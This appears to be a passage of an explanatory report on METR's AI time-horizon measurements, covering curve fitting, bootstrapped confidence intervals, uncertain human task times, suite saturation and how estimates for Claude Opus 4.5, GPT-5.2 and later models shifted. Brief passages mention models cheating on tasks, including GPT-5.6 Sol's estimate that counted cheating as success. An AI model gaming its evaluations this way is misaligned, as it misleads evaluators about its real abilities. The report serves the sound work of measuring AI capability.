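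Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken or wrongly scored, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR identified seven problematic tasks, about 4% of the suite, while reviewing failed runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Faults at that rate have little effect on a 50% estimate, where the model fails many sound tasks anyway, but they rule out a 99% estimate.

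### Are longer tasks always harder?

Kwa thought a spline would be better than the logistic curve for estimating the higher success rates. A spline is a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, so its shape can follow the data. METR had not used one because it wanted a method that was easy to understand, and because it had too few tasks to estimate many more numbers per model. METR was also concerned about speed, since reproducing its results takes about 300,000 separate fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

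Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, worked around the shortage of tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) by fitting a single spline shared by all the AIs, so that every model's results helped to determine its shape. They used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. The spline replaces log₂ of human time in the formula. It can rise steeply or gently but can never fall, and it would be a straight line if METR's assumption were right.

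Their second method adds item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques developed for exams. The percentage of questions a student gets right depends partly on how hard the questions are, so item-response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. For example, a question that only the strongest students answer correctly must be hard.

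METR simplifies this by using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. This lets it score each AI without reference to the others, but it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian instead gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value the spline gives for its length. They also accounted for the fact that repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result. If METR's curve were right and each run were independent, an AI would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time, but in the data this happened 83% of the time.

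The spline was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes of human time, so a typical half-hour task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for an AI than a typical two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph.

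One possible cause is that baseliners spend time on short tasks reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. This makes a task longer without making it harder for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four, to check that the new curves were better and not just more flexible. Both of their methods were more accurate than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six AIs, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

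The re-estimate gives little reason to revise Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, because that horizon is almost ten times longer than the top of the flat stretch and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is more sensitive to the re-estimate because it is at the upper end of the flat stretch. Difficulty barely changes with task length there, so a very small change in a model's success rate can move its horizon by many minutes.

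Others have found METR's assumption good enough. *BRIDGE* (2026) applied item-response theory to several tests at once and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans. Moss saw little curvature in METR's own data, but a lot of scatter.

The Berkeley results conflict with these less than they first appear to. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled each AI's estimated ability to fit METR's graph, without converting it into human time, and the result matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's method therefore seems to measure the AIs' relative ability well, even where its conversion of ability into minutes is doubtful. Neither method uses the AIs' release dates when fitting the curves, so the exponential growth does not depend on the conversion assumption in any hidden way either.

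The evidence for the straight line covers only the range of METR's tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. There could be another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length, and horizons would shoot up there with little real improvement. Difficulty could also rise steeply, in which case large improvements would barely lengthen the horizon.

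## Why could the tasks not pin the figure down?

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than 20. It is this wide mainly because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and because the model's results varied greatly among tasks of similar length.

### How METR resamples its results

The interval answers a hypothetical question: how different might the estimate have been if METR had written another set of tasks of the same kind? METR cannot write a new suite to find out, so it builds thousands of imitation suites from the tasks it already has. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. Kwa and colleagues describe a version with three levels, which works as follows:

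1. METR draws task families at random until it has as many as the real suite. It can draw the same family repeatedly, so some families appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Within each family, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each task, it draws from the model's runs in the same way.
4. It recalculates the family weights, fits a new success curve and records the 50% horizon.

METR does this 10,000 times, sorts the results, and discards the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

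When a suite has dozens of families, each one is missing from about 37% of the resampled suites, so the interval shows how heavily an estimate depends on a few families. METR resamples families first because the tasks within each one are so alike that treating them as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

Random variation between runs accounts for little of the interval's width. METR later ran Opus 4.5 on the same 170 tasks with different software and got 270 minutes instead of 289. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more, from 122 minutes to 164, but even a change of about a third is small compared with an interval whose upper bound is 11 times its lower bound.

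The choice of tasks matters far more, because tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty for an AI. METR's later data include five RE-Bench problems, each assigned a length of eight hours. Opus 4.5 solved one every time, another never, and the other three 25%, 25% and 50% of the time. The average is 40%, close to the 43% that its December curve predicts for an eight-hour task. But a simulated suite that repeated the first problem and omitted the second would make the model look much stronger.

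A resampled set of tasks that makes Opus 4.5 look stronger would often make other models look stronger too. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they can complete. But METR resamples separately for each model, so its published intervals do not show how often Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same resampled tasks.

Resampling more times also cannot add longer tasks. The imitation suites contain only tasks METR has already written, and none of those is longer than about 30 hours. When an imitation suite gives a horizon of 40 hours, that number comes entirely from extending the curve.

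### Why the upper end runs away

METR needs a model to fail some tasks to find the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. If Opus 4.5 had passed every task, no finite horizon would fit the results best. It passed most of the short tasks, and there are enough of these to fix the left end of its curve, but the right end depends on a few long tasks. If a resampled suite leaves out several that the model failed, the curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

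A simplified calculation shows how lopsided this is. Suppose the curve always passes through a success rate of 74% at 46 minutes, as Opus 4.5's does, and only the success rate on eight-hour tasks changes:

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 23% | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 33% | about 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 43% (the December curve) | about 4 hours 50 minutes |
| 53% | about 10 hours 30 minutes |
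| 63% | about 80 hours |

Losing 20 percentage points on the eight-hour tasks roughly halves the horizon, while gaining 20 multiplies it by about 16. The real fit uses tasks of every length, so its estimate changes less, but it is lopsided for the same reason.

Only 14 of TH1's 170 tasks were eight hours or longer, so ten percentage points on those tasks is a difference of only between one and two tasks. Seven of the 14 were RE-Bench problems, all set at exactly eight hours, so at most seven tasks were longer than that.

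The lengths of these tasks are also unusually uncertain. METR had measured human times for only six of the 14 and estimated the other eight, whereas across the whole suite it estimated only about one in eight. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a likely reason: METR let baseliners drop tasks when they were making no progress, and mostly cut them off at eight hours. Measured times are therefore scarce at about the task lengths where they were most needed to evaluate Opus 4.5.

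The many shorter tasks do little to narrow the estimate, because a result is most informative when success and failure were equally likely. In a logistic model, the information in one result is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance, so it takes about 25 tasks of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same point about Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, where the interval depends largely on the tasks the model completes about half the time.

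### Saturation

A test is saturated when it can no longer separate the strongest models. On an ordinary test, their scores then cluster just below 100%. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up first in the confidence interval, where the upper bound rises much faster than the estimate.

Opus 4.5 still failed about a quarter of the time overall, so TH1 was not fully saturated in December 2025. But the intervals for successive record-holders suggest that it was getting close. The table uses METR's January 2026 estimates, which are still based on the original 170 tasks but differ slightly from the estimates METR first published.

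| Model | 50% horizon | Estimate ÷ bottom of interval | Top of interval ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The uncertainty below the estimate grew only a little over the year. The uncertainty above it was the smaller of the two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but much the larger for Opus 4.5. The top of the Opus 4.5 interval also changes between calculations. METR has published values of 20 hours 25 minutes, 21 hours 8 minutes and 21 hours 25 minutes for the same 170 tasks.

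Adding long tasks helps for a while. With TH1.1, the top of the Opus 4.5 interval fell to 2.3 times the estimate, but most of that improvement was lost with the next Claude model, Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the Opus 4.6 interval as 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, says the intervals "blow up" because the tasks are nearly saturated, and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

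### Better at eight hours than at three

Opus 4.5's success rate did not fall steadily as tasks got longer, unlike its fitted curve. The table compares the success rates that forum commenters read off METR's charts with the curve's prediction for a task in the middle of each length range.

| Human time | Opus 4.5's success rate | Predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | about 25% | 58% |
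| 4–16 hours | about 50% | 43% |
| 16–32 hours | 0% | 29% |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is ambiguous because its success rate did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. Nguyen and Fithian have to assume that a model's success rate always falls with length, so that it equals 50% at only one point. Opus 4.5's rate fell below 50% by the two-to-four-hour range, came back to about 50% on longer tasks, and then dropped to zero. Someone could reasonably read its horizon as two hours or less, or as close to 16 hours. METR's curve gives a compromise of 4 hours 49 minutes, but nothing in the data visibly changes at that length.

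In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, Goel asked what would happen if METR set the horizon at the start of the first range of task lengths in which a model's success rate falls below 50%. For Opus 4.5 that would be two hours at most, less than METR's published estimate for GPT-5. The rule is harsh, because one unlucky group of tasks would cancel the model's successes on all longer ones, but it shows how much the record depends on letting successes on long tasks make up for failures on shorter ones.

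The dip could be partly bad luck. If Opus 4.5 had a 58% chance on each of the six tasks of two to four hours, it would solve two or fewer about one time in five. The failures on the longest tasks are no stronger evidence. If there were five tasks of 16 to 32 hours, a model with a 29% chance on each would fail all of them about 18% of the time.

But luck in the runs does not explain why other Claude models had the same weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every two-to-four-hour task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better on tasks of eight to 16 hours than on those of two to four. According to one commenter, the success rates of OpenAI's models, except o4-mini, fell fairly steadily as tasks got longer. All these models faced the same tasks, so Claude models probably have trouble with something in the two-to-four-hour group. Goel's explanation, that Anthropic avoided training its models on hacking,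 fits this pattern, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

For tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty still rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time in Nguyen and Fithian's data, which include models released up to May 2026. This does not support the same commenter's suspicion that recent training methods, which reward models for passing automatically checked tasks, had broken the link between length and difficulty altogether.

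Goel had also suspected that the very short SWAA questions were creating most of the link between task length and success. Another reader removed them from the 2025 paper's data. Length then explained about 51% of the variation in average success, down from 83%, but success fell by almost the same amount with each doubling of length (7.6 percentage points instead of 7.2). A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers the share of variation that length explains. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the differences in success between them, even if it mattered a great deal in general.

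Longer tasks are harder for AIs on average, across many tasks and models. But Opus 4.5's estimate depends on groups of only about six tasks, and the average is a poor predictor of how one model will do on so few.

### Could training have raised the score?

Goel had argued that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on exercises like METR's 14 tasks of one to four hours, many of which are in cybersecurity. The 14 tasks of eight hours or more are a separate group.

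The commenter who saw Opus 4.5 gain most on tasks of four to 16 hours also saw some progress on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour and of two to four hours. Another commenter compared the results with Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement and found Opus 4.5 about on schedule for tasks of four to eight hours, about a month early for two to four hours, and about three months early for eight to 16 hours.

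This reply weakens the cybersecurity explanation. If training on hacking exercises had produced the jump, the model should not still fail three-quarters of the tasks in the range where those exercises are concentrated. The reply does much less to answer the objection about sample size, because the longer tasks that raised Opus 4.5's figure are also scarce. That objection is, if anything, stronger for this model than for the earlier ones Goel had in mind.

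Training may also have helped on the long tasks, as Goel acknowledged. Half of the tasks that take eight hours or more are RE-Bench problems in machine-learning research, a subject developers work hard on for commercial reasons.

The most serious version of the worry is that a model has already seen the tasks. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including every RE-Bench problem. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, which provides some evidence on this. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing the RE-Bench problems accounted for almost all of that drop. On the four of them that Opus 4.5 had solved half the time or less, Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100%.

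Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR concluded that the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

So leaked tasks probably did not inflate Opus 4.5's score. The check cannot rule out a benefit from practice on similar problems, because a model trained on hundreds of machine-learning exercises would also do better on private machine-learning tasks. Such a model would be better at machine learning, so its score would be misleading only if read as a measure of software work in general.

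### How long do the tasks really take people?

METR's resampling treats every human time as exact, but the true times are far from certain. In March 2026, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and its researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual successful attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. So a task estimated at 12 hours could easily take a typical expert three hours, or 48.

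Errors like these do more than blur the result. The tasks at the top of any list of noisy measurements tend to be there partly because their errors went upward, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. That would exaggerate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR tried two corrections:

- It capped every task's length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.
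- It added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended that trend backwards to guess the result with no error at all. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to 60%. The effect was small for every model before Opus 4.5.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the models' horizons. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The small increase is unsurprising because errors that vary at random from task to task partly cancel out. Kwa had also reported that adding random error to the baseline times barely changed METR's results.

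Counting failed human attempts made a bigger difference. METR averages only the successful ones, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%, which would put Opus 4.5 between about 6 hours 10 minutes and 7 hours 5 minutes. METR agrees that counting failures would raise the estimates.

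The correction for failed attempts and METR's correction for noisy task lengths happen to be similar in size and opposite in direction. Applying both would put Opus 4.5 between 4 hours 20 minutes and 5 hours, very close to its original estimate. This isn't much reassurance, since the corrections come from separate analyses and METR's could be anywhere between zero and 60%.

A systematic error would be more serious, because it would affect every task in the same direction and so would not cancel out. METR's baseliners might, as a group, be faster or slower than the typical expert they stand in for. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the group were off by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 hours 5 minutes to about 11 hours. Resampling cannot detect such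 an error, since every resampled suite would contain it.

METR's task lengths also depend on how it averages people's times. According to Kwa, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer. The choice is more a convention than a mistake, but that difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on the graph.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, because METR has not published the necessary data. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it. If stronger baseliners did get the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and so would the strongest models' horizons.

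## What happened when METR added tasks and scored the rivals?

METR released its enlarged task suite, TH1.1, on 29 January 2026, six weeks after the Opus 4.5 result. On the new suite, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a much narrower confidence interval. A few days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the record. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered Opus 4.5's horizon to about 4.9 hours, almost the same as the original estimate.

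### The enlarged suite

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, leaving 228. All 73 come from HCAST. METR had left them out of the March 2025 paper, and they had since passed its quality checks. METR removed or rewrote tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily cheat.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
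| RE-Bench problems | 7 | 5 |
| SWAA questions | 66 | 66 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

METR also updated 53 of the tasks it kept. It changed the definitions of 27, the human times of 13, and both for another 13. That left only 102 of the 228 tasks unchanged from TH1.

METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, to 31, and made them more varied. RE-Bench's machine-learning problems fell from half of these tasks to about a sixth. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The new suite gives much more evidence about which long tasks a model can do, but slightly less about how long those tasks take people. If METR's researchers tend to guess too high or too low, that error now affects most of the long tasks.

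METR did not expect the suite to last. It acknowledged in the announcement that TH1.1 had relatively few tasks too hard for the newest models, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the suite as "nearly saturated".

METR re-scored only 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1 estimate. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been far behind the leaders when they came out, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The points for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in METR's long-run trend are still TH1 estimates.

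### From Vivaria to Inspect

At the same time, METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Such software sets up each task, runs the model on it and records the result. The choice of software should not affect the score, but a model may do better or worse with slightly different prompts and tools.

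To find out how much this mattered, METR ran five models on the old TH1 tasks with both programs.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

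The changes go in both directions, so neither program is consistently better. METR then compared each model's scores task by task. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts or tools suited them slightly better. It reported no significant difference for the three Claude models. Average scores across the five models were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks, about as many as chance would produce.

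The difference between the two programs nearly disappeared on the new suite. METR ran three models with both programs and got 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. The 17% loss that o3 showed on the old tasks did not recur on the new ones, which suggests that much of it was noise.

The switch lowered Opus 4.5's estimate by 19 minutes at most, and some of that drop is probably ordinary variation between runs, so the switch can't explain why the estimate went up.

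### Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes

The TH1.1 estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, 11% above the old estimate of 289. The 95% confidence interval narrowed to 170–729 minutes, from 110–1,268 minutes in METR's January recalculation of TH1. The upper bound was about four times the lower bound, down from more than 11 times.

METR judged in December that a horizon above 20 hours would be surprising, and the new interval supports that with test results. The interval still doesn't account for errors in the human times, but ErnestScribbler estimates that random errors would widen it only slightly, so most of the improvement is real.

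The model's 80% horizon rose by a larger proportion, from 27 minutes to 42. Its 50% horizon was now about 7.6 times its 80% horizon, down from 10.7 times. The unusually flat success curve that METR remarked on in December was therefore partly due to the old tasks.

### Why old scores moved

Other models moved further than Opus 4.5. These are the changes for the models that METR listed in both versions:

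| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

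None of these models had changed, but a time horizon summarises how a model does on a particular set of tasks, so a different set gives a different number. Suppose a suite has six three-hour tasks and a model passes two. If METR adds six more three-hour tasks and the model passes five of those, its success rate at that length rises from 33% to 58%, and the whole curve shifts towards longer tasks. Revising the human times has a similar effect. If METR decides that a task takes people four hours instead of two, every model that passes it gets credit for a longer task.

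METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall, but accepts that the suite now measures something slightly different. The estimates for the 2023 models fell and those for recent models rose, so the doubling time since 2023 became shorter.

The 35% drop in the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 must come from the tasks and from chance, not from a change in software, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria just before OpenAI withdrew it. Estimates for the GPT-4 models also shift especially easily, because their horizons lie in the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes.

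METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is a narrow exception, at 3.6 minutes against an old lower limit of 4.0. This agreement is less reassuring because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170. METR makes this point about the doubling time, and it also applies to individual models.

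Small differences between models disappeared when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1. The later GPT-4's horizon was 57% longer than the earlier one's on TH1, but the two were practically equal on TH1.1.

Opus 4.5's lead also shrank, though less dramatically. In December its horizon was 78% longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 3 February METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the new graph with a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes, which reduced the lead to 35%. Opus 4.5's horizon had been more than twice as long as GPT-5's, and was now one and a half times as long.

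By TH1 estimates, Opus 4.5 made the largest jump in the record since METR started the graph. By TH1.1 estimates, the steps from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 (about 100%) and from o3 to GPT-5 (about 77%) were both much larger than the step to Opus 4.5. (METR did not re-score Grok 4, which briefly held the record between o3 and GPT-5.) The forum commenters who thought in December that the jump was partly an artefact seem to have been right, but not for the reason they gave. They expected Opus 4.5's true figure to be lower, but it stayed roughly the same and the older models' estimates rose.

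OpenAI's recent models gained more than Anthropic's. o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by between 29% and 55%, while the three Claude models in the table rose by between 7% and 18%. Perhaps the added tasks suit OpenAI's models, or the old ones suited Claude. The difference doesn't support a strong conclusion, because the comparison covers only three models from each company, and each company's models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

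### The rivals' scores

METR added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 3 February and GPT-5.2 on 4 February. It tested GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting, which lets the model think for longer before it acts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 hours 57 minutes | 43 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 hours 57 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
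| GPT-5.2 (high) | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |

One rival, GPT-5.2, beat Opus 4.5 by 23%. Opus 4.5 had held the record for 47 days. GPT-5.2 was already on sale when METR announced that record, so Opus 4.5 was probably not the most capable model available at the time, at least by METR's measure.

GPT-5.2 is probably slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at METR's tasks, but the evidence doesn't support much confidence. GPT-5.2's confidence interval ran from 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes, and each model's estimate is well inside the other's interval. The gap between the two estimates is also smaller than the 34% by which Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate moved when METR ran the same tasks again with different software. GPT-5.2 also led on the 80% horizon, but that is only weak confirmation, since the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve.

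GPT-5.2's increase over Opus 4.5 was smaller than Opus 4.5's increase over the previous record-holder on the same tasks. Some people still treated it as a breakthrough. Dan (2026) wrote in *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* that GPT-5.2 had "redefined scalable cognition ceilings".

In December, METR had not yet scored Gemini 3 Pro, so it was unclear whether that model would have taken the record first. Its score shows that it would not have. Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's tasks was 35% longer, although the two models were level at 80% success.

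In December, Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50% but trailed it at 80%. On the new suite, Opus 4.5 led at both levels, clearly at 50% and by one minute at 80%.

METR apparently skipped GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, and scored its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. GPT-5.2-Codex is missing from both METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026, and its short list of recent models still without a score. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon was about the same as ordinary GPT-5.2's, so there is no sign that METR missed a big jump, but what GPT-5.2-Codex would have scored is unknown.

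### The mistake in the curve fitting

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that had affected all its published time horizons. METR had described its method as maximum likelihood, but its code, as METR explained later that month, had been maximising something slightly different:

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and β is the curve's slope. The second term penalizes steepness, a technique called regularization. C, which METR had set to 10, controls how much the fit matters compared with the penalty.

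Statisticians often use regularization on purpose, because when there are few data, a handful of lucky or unlucky results can make the best-fitting curve much too steep. The penalty keeps the slope reasonable by pulling it towards a particular value. Here that value was zero, which would mean that a task's length has no effect on whether the model succeeds. METR had no reason to favour zero, and it says that pulling each model's slope towards the average of all the models would have made more sense.

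The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. It didn't apply to shifting the curve left or right, so each curve still matched the model's average success rate across the suite. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve tilts around a point where success is well above 50%, and flattening it moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Flattening a weak model's curve moves the 50% point to shorter tasks, because the model fails most of the tasks and its curve tilts around a point below 50%.

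In an invented example, one model succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and another on 25%, and those rates stay fixed. Both have a true slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length, which the penalty reduces by a tenth, to 0.45.

| | True slope | Flattened slope |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 4 hours 35 minutes | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 40 minutes | 39 minutes |
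| Weak model, 50% horizon | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 1 minute 55 seconds | 1 minute 18 seconds |

The strong model's 50% horizon is 18% too long, while its 80% horizon is almost right. Both of the weak model's horizons are too short, the 80% horizon by about a third. METR found the same pattern in its real results. Correcting the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' by less. It generally raised 80% horizons, most of all for the earlier models.

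METR raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. It left the penalty in its code because that was easier than taking it out.

By 21 March, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon in METR's data was about 4.9 hours, 8% below the January figure. GPT-5.2 fell to about 5.9 hours and Gemini 3 Pro to about 3.7, so the order did not change. GPT-5.2's lead over Opus 4.5 shrank slightly, to 20%.

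The corrected figure is within a few minutes of December's 4 hours 49 minutes, coincidentally, because the new tasks had raised the estimate by about as much as the correction lowered it. The December figure contained the same error, and METR's account of how the penalty affects strong models implies that a correct fit to the original 170 tasks would have given Opus 4.5 a lower estimate.

Both versions of the TH1.1 figure still circulate. Some tables list Opus 4.5 at the uncorrected 5 hours 20 minutes beside a corrected 11 hours 59 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

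## What did METR build when later models outran the graph?

The enlarged suite, TH1.1, could rank the strongest models for only a few months. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It then assessed individual models with small sets of hard tasks. In November it reported results on TH2, a set of much longer tasks, and on some tasks that call for judgment.

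### From 12 hours to "unreliable"

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the graph on 20 February 2026, three weeks after releasing TH1.1. It first estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. The March correction to the curve fitting lowered the 50% horizon by 17%, to just under 12 hours. That was about 2.4 times the corrected figure for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months before Opus 4.6.

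The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of the interval was slightly above METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, so the new model was very probably better, but nobody could say by how much. The top of the interval was more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, the guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Cotra doubted that METR's evaluation team could write enough new tasks of the same kind to measure it.

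On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major advance, and put a notice on the graph saying "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR also listed three recent models that had no score: Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3.

The limit is well below the suite's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. A rough calculation shows why. Take two models whose success curves are as steep as Opus 4.5's was in December, one with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the other with a horizon of 32:

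| Human time | 16-hour horizon, predicted success | 32-hour horizon, predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 60% | 69% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 30 hours | 41% | 51% |

The second model's horizon is twice as long, but its success rate on each kind of task is only about ten percentage points higher. On 19 long tasks, it would solve about two more. If a model either always solves a given task or never does, the count would also vary by about two depending on which 19 tasks METR happened to write. METR could therefore easily mistake one model for the other.

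The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. That is about nine times the length of the longest task, so the estimate supports only the conclusion that the model passed nearly every task under that scoring.

### No upper bound for Mythos 5

In June, METR (2026) published a short assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, based on pre-release testing. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some focused on research and development, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. It did not try to estimate a time horizon.

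A test gives an upper bound on a model's abilities when the model fails. If a model can't do any of a set of one-week projects, it presumably can't be trusted with one-month projects either. But Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities with these tasks, and that doing so by testing alone would require developing more hard ones.

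Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A suite of tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring would tend to miss these mistakes of judgment.

METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It also called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement. METR could not have drawn either conclusion from the 38 tasks alone, because a model far above the trend might also have passed them. It relied partly on what it knew about earlier models and partly on a little extra information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

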